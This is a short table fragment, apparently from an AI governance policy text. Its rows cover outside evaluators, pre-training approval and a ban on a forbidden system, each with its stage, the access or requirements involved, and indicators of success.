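| Outside evaluators | Training, post-training and internal use | Internal documents, interviews, test results and some technical access | Evaluators find problems the company had missed or kept quiet, and publish them |
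| Approval before training | Design, data collection and pretraining | The training plan, security arrangements, forecasts of capability and conditions for stopping | Reviews lead to repairs before the run, and the forecasts roughly match the finished model |
| Ban | Design onwards | A workable definition of the forbidden system, and a way to detect it | Inspectors catch violations planted to test them, and permitted research continues |
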